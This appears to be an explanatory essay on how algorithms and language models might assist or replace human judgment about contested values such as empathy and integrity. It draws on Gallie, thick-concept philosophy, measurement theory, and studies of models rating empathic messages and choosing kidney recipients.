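# Assisting and replacing human moral judgment with algorithms

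## Contested values and the steps of interpreting them

A moral judgment is a person's reasoned conclusion about what is right, wrong, admirable or blameworthy. Researchers have been trying for about twenty years to give machines a part in forming such judgments. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology, the earliest of which, from 2006, concerned ethical advice. Twenty-four of the papers dealt with predicting moral values from text, nine with systems that give ethical advice, and four with models that make ethical judgments themselves. The usual tool today is the language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. A user can ask it to label a message as empathic, advise on a quarrel, or draft the reasons for a decision about an employee.

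Many of these requests depend on contested values, which people share while disagreeing, with reasons, about what they require. Almost nobody is against integrity, but people who admire it still argue over whether a particular whistleblower had it. Someone has to interpret the value by working out what it means and what it requires in the case at hand. A machine can assist with this while the judgment remains the person's own, but its output can also replace the person's judgment, even when a person formally signs the decision. Much of the dispute is about what makes a judgment a person's own.

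### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the standard account of why some of these disagreements never end and are still reasonable in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He begins with two people who disagree about a picture. If one says it is painted in oils and the other says tempera, they agree about what the words mean, and one of them is wrong about the paint. If they argue over whether the picture is a work of art, they may agree about the paint and everything else on the canvas but differ over what should count as art.

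To show how such a quarrel can persist without anyone being muddled, Gallie imagines a championship in a game something like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling. One relies on speed, another on direction, others on height, swerve or spin. There are no points and no judges, and the champions are simply the team that plays the game best. Each team's supporters believe that theirs does, and they keep trying to win over the waverers. Gallie draws seven conditions from the example:

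1. The concept appraises. To apply it is to credit someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, because they can rank its parts in different orders of importance.
4. It is open. Circumstances change what counts as the achievement, and nobody can lay down in advance how.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
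6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar, such as a founding model or a tradition, whose authority they all accept.
7. It is at least plausible that the continuing competition sustains or develops the original achievement as well as anything could.

Democracy is one of Gallie's real examples. Some people think it mainly means that a majority can choose and remove governments, others that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching political office, and others that citizens continuously take part in political life. A country with clean elections and an apathetic public does well on majority power and badly on participation, so two informed observers can disagree about how democratic it is even when they have the same statistics.

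The first five conditions define essential contestedness. Gallie added the last two to meet the objection that the teams might be playing different games and only imagine that they are rivals. If "the champions" meant the fastest bowlers to one crowd and the straightest bowlers to another, the phrase would stand for two concepts, and there would be nothing to argue about once somebody pointed this out. The teams are in the same contest because they share an exemplar.

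This gives a way to distinguish real contest from error, ambiguity and vagueness. People can resolve an error by checking the facts. They can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, such as the integrity of a database or the integrity of a judge. They can resolve vagueness by stipulating a threshold, such as how many pages make a letter "long". In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker and Atkinson (2026) apply Gallie to medical education and argue that contest can't be resolved in these ways. On their view, imposing a single correct definition on a concept like professionalism impoverishes it, because the dispute is over how to rank competing goods. In practice, these problems overlap. Gallie granted that a contested concept is liable to be ambiguous at the start and stays vague throughout.

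In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts across 10 countries what five values commonly cited in AI ethics guidelines mean in their own cultural contexts. The experts tended to treat privacy as collective and relational, while the guidelines treat it as individual. They tended to treat fairness as equity in access and representation, while the guidelines treat it as parity in outcomes. The interviews are evidence that such readings exist, but the sample is too small to show much about how common they are. It is also hard to tell whether the experts and the guideline writers are contesting one concept of fairness or using one word for two. By Gallie's test, that depends on whether both groups claim to be heirs of the same thing.

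This does not make contested concepts a matter of taste. Gallie conceded that no general principle decides which use of such a concept is best, but he thought that arguments about them still have force. For example, a fine display of fast bowling may convert a wavering supporter of another team because it brings out something the supporter already valued in how the game should be played. Firmer supporters take notice but do not switch teams. The convert has changed sides for a reason, even though that reason does not compel everyone.

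In *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, the philosopher Väyrynen accepts much of this description but denies that it is specific to values. Suppose that one day brings long, mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain. Which day was more painful depends on how one weighs intensity against duration. People can reasonably weigh them differently, and new circumstances can change the weighting. Yet Väyrynen argues that "painful" is not evaluative in meaning, and neither are "money" or "same species", which behave in much the same way. He thinks such concepts are contestable because they have several dimensions. He adds that people often settle these disputes by negotiation. If a hospital is short of pain relief, its staff must decide which patients to help first. They can agree on a weighting for that purpose without claiming to have discovered what pain really is, and the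 concept remains contestable afterwards.

If he is right, we can't decide who or what should apply a concept just because the concept is contestable. Otherwise the same rule would apply to telling coyotes from wolves.

### Thick and thin concepts

Saying that someone has empathy or integrity both praises them and describes them in a fairly definite way, which matters for machines. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Thin concepts such as good, right and ought evaluate but describe very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which evaluates her positively and describes her as willing to face risk. Selfishness is a negative thick concept. It applies only to acts that involve putting oneself ahead of others, so plenty of bad acts are not selfish.

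Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". They usually give someone a reason to act, and whether they apply depends on how things are. Philosophers have not agreed on a sharper definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that anyone who believes in objective values will say that good and right are also guided by the world.

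Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the facts alone can settle a thick verdict, such as whether a remark is rude. She thought that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude. If this holds in general, whoever establishes the description has also established the verdict. The usual reply is that many people reject the values behind some thick words. They will agree that something is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it as lewd. Foot's defenders can answer that a word may still apply when someone refuses to use it, just as a person who dislikes the word "prune" can still be eating one. The dispute remains open. John McDowell has made the related argument that someone wholly outside the outlook behind a thick concept could not follow how it is used in new cases.

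### A hospital and its letters

For example, a hospital might have 2,000 written replies from its staff to patients who complained, and its management might want to know which replies showed empathy.

One complaint comes from a woman whose father lay in a corridor for nine hours while his condition worsened, and whose family heard nothing. She could receive three different replies. In the first, a nurse writes that she wept over the letter and thought of her own father, but she apologises for the long wait, which bothered the daughter least. In the second, a ward manager understands that the silence was what hurt, and he explains in dry prose what the staff knew, when they knew it, and why nobody rang. The third comes from a clerk who skimmed the complaint and adapted a kindly template, yet it makes the daughter feel for the first time that somebody has listened.

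If empathy means sharing another person's feelings, the nurse's reply best fits the definition. If it means understanding what the person is going through, the ward manager's reply does. If it means making the person feel understood, the clerk succeeded and the other two may have failed. Each definition is defensible and describes something a hospital has reason to want.

Psychologists disagree about whether these are versions of one thing. Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, counts eight phenomena that go by the name and maintains that they are related but separate psychological states, not components of a single whole. Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, define it as the ability and tendency to share and understand other people's internal states, and treat it as one construct with several distinct components. In Gallie's terms, Batson treats the word as ambiguous, while Zaki and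 Ochsner's definition leaves room for a contest over how to weight the components. On Batson's view, the hospital could stop arguing, replace the one label with several, and report each separately.

That would certainly be clearer, but it would not be enough, because the management asked in order to praise some replies and improve others, not to learn about psychological states. As soon as it asks which of the labels deserves praise, the staff will disagree as they did before.

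### Integrity and the doctor who spoke up

A harder case arises at the same invented hospital. A junior doctor discovers that a colleague misread a scan, delaying a patient's diagnosis by two months. She promises to let him tell the patient. Ten days later he has not done so, and she tells the patient and reports the error to the department under her own name. She still feels torn. She and the colleague have applied for the same senior post. Did she act with integrity?

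According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, ordinary talk about integrity combines two intuitions, that it is a relation to oneself and that it is connected to acting morally. Most theories account well for one intuition but poorly for the other.

Integrity can be understood as wholeness. Harry Frankfurt described people as having levels of desires, including desires about their desires, and a fully integrated person brings these levels into harmony and endorses the result without reservation. The doctor falls short because she is still torn. Critics of this conception would defend her. They point out that a used-car salesman who lies wholeheartedly meets Frankfurt's standard, and Cheshire Calhoun has argued that settling every inner conflict can itself undermine integrity. If the patient and the colleague both had real claims on the doctor, her unease may count in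 her favour.

Bernard Williams instead thought that integrity means holding to the commitments that give one's life its identity. On this view, the clinician acted with integrity if candour with patients is central to her work, but not if her loyalty to colleagues runs deeper. An assessor would have to know her well to tell which commitment runs deeper, and she might be wrong about it herself.

For Calhoun, integrity is a social virtue. A person with integrity stands up for her own best judgment among people who are trying together to find out what is worth doing, and she also has proper respect for their judgment, which the fanatic lacks. On this view the signed report matters a great deal, and an anonymous note would have looked much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account depends mostly on the phrase "proper respect", and that nobody has made very clear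 what it means.

Other philosophers make morality part of integrity. Elizabeth Ashford's "objective integrity" requires a sure grasp of one's real obligations, so the doctor has it only if breaking her promise was compatible with those obligations. This doesn't match how people use the word, since someone can think the Pope is seriously wrong about the role of women in the Church and still call him a man of integrity. Mark Halfon requires only a conscientious and clear-headed effort to do what is best, and he accepts that a Nazi bent on genocide could in principle have integrity.

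In public life, "integrity" often has a more modest sense, close to incorruptibility. *Integrity and Fragmentation*, which favours understanding integrity as the integration of the self, acknowledges that people commonly use a "much thinner notion" when ministers are caught doing wrong.

*Integrity and Fragmentation* leaves out an everyday standard by which the doctor's position is awkward. She stood to gain a post from her colleague's disgrace, and an assessor would want to know whether that motivated her.

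Two assessors could agree on every fact in her file and still reach opposite verdicts, and they would also want different evidence in the file. One conception requires evidence about her state of mind, another about her history, and another about what she said in front of her colleagues, while Ashford's requires an answer to the moral question itself.

### Five steps from a value to a verdict

Interpreting a contested value takes five steps. People rarely go through them in order, but each is a separate task, and a machine could take on more or less of each.

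**Choosing a conception.** The hospital has to decide which of the rival conceptions of empathy it means. It could ask a language model to list the conceptions in the literature, to work out which one its complaints policy presupposes, or to recommend one. It could also skip this step without noticing. If managers upload the letters and ask only whether each is empathic, the labels will reflect a conception, or a mixture of conceptions, that nobody at the hospital chose. Researchers have often left their conceptions unstated too. Vida and colleagues found that 61 of the 92 papers they examined did not define the moral terms they used.

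**Setting criteria.** A conception is too general to sort letters with. If empathy means understanding, one criterion might be that the reply identifies the particular harm the patient described. A machine could draft such criteria, test them on fifty letters and flag the letters where the criteria give odd results. Bowker and Atkinson warn that any such rubric "captures a conception, not the concept". They advise institutions to keep the working conception explicit and open to revision, and to weigh expert judgment alongside the scores.

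**Applying the criteria to cases.** A person or a machine now reads 2,000 letters. The appeal of using a machine is most obvious at this step, because the work is long and dull and human readers tire. Measurement can show how closely a model's labels match those of careful people, but it can't resolve the problems that some letters will still raise. When a reply meets every criterion but strikes every reader as cold, the readers may have to change the criteria, or even the conception, as Gallie's condition of openness would suggest.

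**Weighing the value against others.** Empathy is only one quality a reply should have. A warm admission of fault may be unfair to a nurse whose conduct is still under investigation. In the doctor's case, integrity may conflict with kindness to a colleague. On some conceptions, integrity itself includes both keeping the promise and respecting the patient's claim to the truth, and these conflict. A machine could list the relevant considerations and estimate the consequences of each option. It could also propose a ranking or assign numerical weights to the considerations.

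**Giving a verdict and answering for it.** Finally, the hospital says which replies showed empathy and whether the doctor acted with integrity. Anyone judged unfavorably can ask why. To be answerable for a decision is to be the person who can be asked to justify it and who owes an answer. Bowker and Atkinson recognize that teachers must eventually pass or fail a trainee, and want them to treat the threshold as a commitment they can defend rather than something they discovered. A language model could draft the verdict and the reasons for a manager to consider, or send both straight to the doctor. It could also produce further reasons whenever the doctor asked for them, but it is much less clear whether producing reasons amounts to answering for a decision.

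The hospital therefore faces three questions. Which of these steps can a machine do well? Which should stay with people even if a machine could do them, and why? If a manager reads the machine's labels, accepts nearly all of them and signs the report, is there a principled way to tell whether the machine has assisted the manager's judgment or replaced it?

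## How well machines recognise empathy, integrity and competing claims

Before anyone can test how well a machine recognises empathy, someone has to define empathy so that a rater can be right or wrong about it. Nobody can directly observe empathy, intelligence or social class. Social scientists call such things constructs and infer them from what they can observe, such as test answers or income. The inference depends on choices that people make before they use any machine.

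### From a concept to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) describes four levels of measurement. The broadest is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. They then turn the definition into an instrument, such as a questionnaire, a scoring guide or a prompt for a language model, and apply it to cases to get measurements. The hospital with 2,000 replies to complaints could start with empathy in general, define it as "understanding what the patient went through", turn that into the question "Does the reply identify the harm the patient described?", and score each letter from 1 to 5. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers appear to jump from the background concept straight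 to the instrument.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that even measuring height requires some choices, such as whether to count shoes and hair. A kitchen designer who measures only standing height may put the worktop out of reach of a person in a wheelchair.

The choices matter more when the thing being measured is a person's worth or need. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures "employee quality" by past salary. This builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the meaning of quality, so even a machine that predicted salary without error would reproduce them.

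Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American healthcare in which developers built models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The developers assumed that these were the neediest patients, and they measured need by the cost of care. But patients with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of these models, they found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. Better prediction of cost would not have fixed this, because the mistake was treating cost as need.

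Sometimes the choice is between competing definitions of a value, such as fairness. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores American defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending, which the company defines as a new arrest within two years. Angwin and colleagues called it unfair because it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend.

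Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that police rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 80% of its flags are correct in each. Its flags are therefore equally reliable for both groups. But among the people whom police never rearrested, it flagged 10 of 50 (20%) in the first group and 4 of 80 (5%) in the second. Several papers have shown that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a dispute about what fairness is, and that conducting it in mathematical terms hides it from the people it affects most.

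Social scientists routinely check whether a measure is reliable and whether it is valid. A measure is reliable if similar inputs get similar scores, and valid to the extent that the scores capture what they are supposed to capture. Validity has several aspects. A good empathy score should cover everything that the chosen conception of empathy includes, and it should correlate with measures that researchers have already validated. It should not track something else, such as the length of a letter or the writer's command of English, and using it should have acceptable consequences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these checks to language models that act as judges.

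The demand for complete coverage is hard to meet when a value is contested, because no single score can cover conflicting conceptions of it. In some research traditions, researchers must agree on one understanding of a construct before anyone can claim to have measured it. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical and ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring. The hospital could do that, but it would still have to decide who chooses the understanding, and a patient might choose differently from a manager.

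### Agreement and chance

The usual way to test a machine judge is to compare its labels with people's. The percentage of matching labels is a poor guide, because two raters who toss coins will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the proportion of cases on which two raters agree and *c* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

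A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Suppose a nurse and a manager each read the same 100 replies. Each calls 50 empathic, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would say "empathic" a quarter of the time and both would say "not empathic" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. By a common convention, this is "substantial" agreement, yet the two readers still disagree on one reply in five. At that rate, they would disagree on 400 of the hospital's 2,000 letters.

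Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the nurse and the manager each call 90 of the 100 replies empathic, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (81 that both call empathic and 1 that both call not empathic). If they actually agree on 82, kappa is zero. A hospital could accurately report "82% agreement", but that figure would not show whether its readers can spot a cold letter.

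When raters use a scale instead of two labels, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. Two raters can then have a high kappa even if they rarely give the same score, and a weighted kappa of 0.6 no longer means that they disagree on one case in five.

### How models rated empathic messages

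Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) ran the test most relevant to the hospital's letters in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (a journal version has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They took 200 English-language text conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one party describes a personal problem and the other tries to offer support. Each collection had its own framework, a set of questions with a rating scale. The four frameworks had 21 questions in total, which the researchers call sub-components.

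The frameworks assess different things. Empathetic Dialogues has one question about empathy, whether the responses show an understanding of the person's feelings, and two others about relevance and fluency. EPITOME, developed for mental health forums, has questions about warmth, exploring the person's experience and communicating an understanding of it. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most of them about how the response would make the recipient feel, such as "understood", "validated" or "cared for". Kumar and colleagues' own framework, Lend an Ear, has questions about what the supporter does, including asking questions, paraphrasing, giving unsolicited advice and turning the conversation to themselves.

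Three communication experts who helped write the study answered every question about every conversation in the relevant collection, giving 3,150 ratings. Two are senior professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, gave 2,844 ratings. Three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave another 3,150. The models' ratings were similar, so the main results use only Gemini's.

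Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its detailed results fit the higher figure.) Agreement varied widely from question to question.

| What the raters judged | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
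|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Shows understanding of feelings (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Uses paraphrase to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates understanding ("Interpretations") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

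Experts agreed most about behaviour that is directly visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice, and much less about whether somebody had communicated understanding. The model's agreement with the experts tended to be higher on questions where the experts agreed more with one another, with a correlation of 0.67 across the questions. For the crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17.

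The model agreed least with the experts on whether a response dismissed the person's emotions. Its agreement was 0.17, and the other two models did no better. The median of 0.60 does not show this weakness, which matters a great deal for a complaints department because a hospital would probably put catching dismissive letters ahead of praising warm ones.

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts took as dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker marked the same line as validating emotions, another as encouraging elaboration and a third as demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters may give credit for good intentions, while experts look at what the message does.

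The same ratings can also produce very different scores depending on how agreement is calculated, so a vendor could report only the most favourable one. Many studies of machine judges treat the experts' median rating as the correct answer and report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. For one expert and the crowd on the question about feeling "accepted", the F1 score was 16.4 when the ratings had to match on the full seven-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to "yes" and "no", the score averaged 68.4 and ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they divided the scale.

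The comparison between 0.58 and 0.60 slightly favours the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another individual expert but compared the model with the median of all three. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than any one person's ratings. Comparing each expert with the average of the other two would have been fairer. The experts also had only a brief overview of the frameworks. Kumar and colleagues expect that the long training normal in communication research would have raised the experts' agreement, and that better prompts might do the same for the models.

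All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures may well understate what current models can do. A newer study, *Reading between the lines* (2026), reports that language models match or exceed people in empathic accuracy, which usually means how well someone infers what another person is feeling. It concludes that the meaning of the words alone can be enough to read emotion accurately. Inferring feelings is a different skill from judging whether a reply was empathic. The clerk who adapted a template, for example, made the daughter feel heard without making much effort to infer what she felt.

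### What agreement with experts establishes

Kumar and colleagues say they measured empathic communication, meaning words that can make someone feel understood, rather than empathy as a trait of the writer. This choice is sensible for text, but it partly decides between competing conceptions of empathy before the rating begins. For example, the fact that the nurse wept over the complaint affects the rating only if it shows in the letter.

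Before the model saw any conversation, the prompt gave it several pages of guidance on good support, based on the researchers' interpretation of the literature. Under this guidance, supporters should validate feelings before solving problems, ask permission before giving advice and mirror the other person's words. The model also received three examples with expert scores. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could apply a conception of empathy that experts had explained to it. The result is good evidence about applying criteria to cases, but little evidence about whether a model could choose that conception itself.

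A different group of experts might have chosen differently. A palliative care doctor, for example, might think that a frank answer shows more empathy than a paraphrase. Agreement among three people from the same discipline, two of whom trained together, can't show whether other experts would agree. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking one measure against another that nobody has properly validated gives false security. For example, COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with scores from other programs that also treat arrests as crimes, but all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

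Ratings from the people who had asked for support give some reason to take the worry seriously. In the Perceived Empathy collection, these people rated how the responses made them feel. On the six questions where a comparison was possible, the crowdworkers' ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with these self-reports, and the experts' ratings only 0.11. If empathy means making the person feel understood, the recipients' ratings ought to be the standard, and the untrained crowdworkers matched them better than the experts did.

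Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that recipients and crowdworkers may both inflate their ratings out of politeness. Their ratings would then be similar even if neither group judged well. The recipients did mostly use the top of the scale. Both explanations fit the data, and neither makes the experts' median rating a neutral measure of empathy.

Low agreement among experts can also have more than one cause. Kumar and colleagues treat it as a sign that a question may be unclear and need refinement, which is often the case. But experts can disagree because they rank the parts of empathy differently, and then a more precise question raises agreement by favouring one ranking. Lend an Ear, for example, asks how far the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding. Paraphrasing is easier to spot than understanding, but the ward manager who explained exactly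 why nobody rang the family might not have paraphrased any of their complaint.

A hospital that wants consistent scores will therefore be tempted to score visible behaviour, and its staff will notice. Jacobs and Wallach recount how American schools that judged teachers by test scores encouraged them to teach to the test. Nurses can similarly learn to paraphrase to raise their scores. Within a year the hospital might have excellent scores and letters that all sound the same.

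The questions can also overlap too much. On Perceived Empathy, the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions were so closely related that Kumar and colleagues question the usefulness of asking them separately. High scores for "seen", "accepted" and "affirmed" may all reflect one favourable impression.

None of the 21 questions covers whether the validation was deserved. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, warns about "over-validation", such as telling someone they did everything right to avoid a hard truth. He thinks models can still learn from experts when to confront people. A judge that scores only validation could reward over-validation.

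There is still a strong case for using the machines. Groh argues that automated judges could let people see how companion chatbots treat their users while keeping the conversations private. Models also follow the conception of empathy in their prompt, which is useful when people disagree about conceptions. The hospital could write three scoring guides, for shared feeling, for understanding and for making the patient feel heard, and have the model apply all of them to all 2,000 letters. That would take 6,000 readings, more than any committee would do. The staff would then know which letters score well on every conception and which depend on the choice, and could spend their time discussing the second group. This only works if the model applies each guide as written, which the hospital would have to check against careful human readers.

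### Scores in place of judgments of character

Integrity is harder to score because less of the evidence is in the text. Kumar's raters had the whole conversation, but the file on the junior doctor who reported her colleague may not show her motives at all. A program scoring her integrity would have to use something else it could observe.

Many American school districts have similarly judged teachers' professional merit with "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach take two cases from O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade, got a low score and lost her job, although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her.

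Clifford's scores are unreliable, since he is very unlikely to have changed so much in a year. Wysocki's case raises the question of which judgment should count when a score conflicts with the views of several people well placed to judge. The districts often gave teachers no way to contest the result. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger also found that one widely used system, EVAAS, consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were non-white, poorer, learning English or in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores reflect existing inequalities than that better teachers avoid such schools.

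Effectiveness is not the same as honesty, and a score for honesty would have a further problem. When most people are honest, even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Universities face this when they use software to detect essays written by language models. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which models wrote 500. If its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 450 machine-written essays and 190 that students wrote themselves. About three in ten of the accused students will be innocent.

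Even a perfect detector would establish only what produced the text. Whether the student was dishonest depends on what the course allowed, what she disclosed and what she thought she was doing. One student may have used a model to correct her grammar and said so in a footnote, while another may have submitted a whole essay from a model under rules that nobody had explained. A misconduct panel has to judge these differences, and if it relies only on the percentage, it treats the software's estimate of authorship as a finding about character.

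Someone could check a score for authorship against the fact of who wrote the text, but they could check a score for integrity only against another person's judgment, made under one of the rival conceptions of integrity. A company could train a program to match its own assessors very closely, and a kappa of 0.9 would show that the program had captured their idea of integrity, including any part of it that was just loyalty to the company.

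### Choosing between two patients

Weighing is the step at which values or claims compete. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined this step by comparing nine language models' answers with those people had given to the same questions in earlier studies. Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini and two of DeepSeek.

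The first experiment had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis or in how many dependants they had. Each model went through the series 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly made the same choice as the majority of people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices about dependants differed from people's. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with one dependant over the one with two in 92% of runs, whereas most people chose the one with two.

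That preference was fragile. When Dickerson and colleagues set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes its output less random, it chose the patient with two dependants in 70% of runs. Describing the second patient first changed the model's preferred patient in about a third of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preferences whatever the order. A weighting that changes with the order of the paragraphs is much harder to defend than one that ignores dependants, which a person might reasonably do on the ground that a childless patient's life is worth no less.

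A second experiment tested how the considerations combine. The researchers made eight profiles by varying age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). They compared the models' choices between all 28 pairs with those of 289 people. Every model agreed with people about the top two profiles and the bottom two. For the four in between, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

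Several models ranked the patients' attributes strictly, so that a second attribute mattered only when patients were equal on the first. Both versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour the young, but they might choose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they had access to their earlier answers, and age first when they did not.

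The third experiment separated easy cases from controversial ones. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models made the same one. In the controversial cases, most models repeatedly chose the patient that most people did not. The models gave more weight than people did to outcomes, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to things like time on the waiting list.

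These results do not prove that the models weighed the claims wrongly. The majority view of survey respondents, mostly from Western and relatively wealthy populations, is not a standard of justice, and the scenarios leave out the medical and legal rules that govern real transplants. The experiment does show that agreement in easy cases is no evidence of agreement in hard ones, so testing a model on obvious cases would give a hospital no good reason to trust it in difficult ones.

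The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. Dickerson and colleagues regard this uniformity as a fault because a single confident answer hides disagreement among reasonable people. They acknowledge that some critics think it unfair to compare many people with one model answering many times, but reply that a hospital would in practice consult one model repeatedly.

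But uniformity has some merit, because patients are entitled to expect that like cases will be treated alike. If a transplant committee gave the kidney to a different sort of patient one time in six and could not say why, the diversity of moral opinion would not justify its choices. A better criticism concerns how models present their recommendations, since a model could recommend the same patient every time and still report that a large minority of people would choose the other one.

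The researchers added the option of flipping a coin to test whether the models would express indecision. People used it in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less often than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Models that so rarely express indecision will refer almost no cases to a person, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to handle only the routine ones.

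Further training helped in part. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. Qwen-3-14B did best. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules fitted to the same data, did about as well. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the models' input did not identify whose decision they were predicting, and different people answer the same question differently.

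After the training, the models chose the coin fairly often, but they had not learned which choices people find hard. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

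## Whether interpreting a value requires a human point of view

A machine that scores badly on a test today may do well after more training. But some philosophers and social scientists think that training won't enable machines to interpret values as well as people do. They usually argue that machines lack the necessary point of view, from which a person who lives among others can see why an act matters.

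### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell gave the best-known argument of this kind in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), which is about moral language rather than machines. One of his targets was R. M. Hare, who held that a word like "kind" combines a description of some behaviour with approval of it. On that view, someone who did not share the approval could still use the word correctly by relying on the description alone.

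McDowell asks his readers to imagine a person who knows which acts the members of a moral community call kind, but who makes no attempt to understand why they admire those acts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, compares this person to an anthropologist who observes the community in an extremely disengaged way. McDowell doubts that such a person could always predict whether the members would call a new act kind.

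*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) discusses the example of tact. It can be tactful to leave a conversation quietly, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it saves them from a blunder. People who understand what tact is for can see what these acts have in common, but someone who recorded only the words and movements would have a growing list of exceptions.

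Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

1. The acts that a thick concept covers share no pattern that anyone could pick out without making evaluations.
2. To apply the concept to new cases, one must therefore share the outlook it belongs to, or at least enter that outlook in imagination.
3. A machine has no such outlook and cannot enter one.
4. So a machine cannot reliably apply thick concepts to new cases.

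McDowell argued only for the first two steps. Philosophers call the first one shapelessness. It is compatible with the view, which most philosophers accept, that two acts cannot differ in tact unless they also differ in some other way, such as who was listening or what the speaker was about to say. McDowell accepts this view too, but he points out that it doesn't follow that all tactful acts form a group that someone could recognise without the concept of tact.

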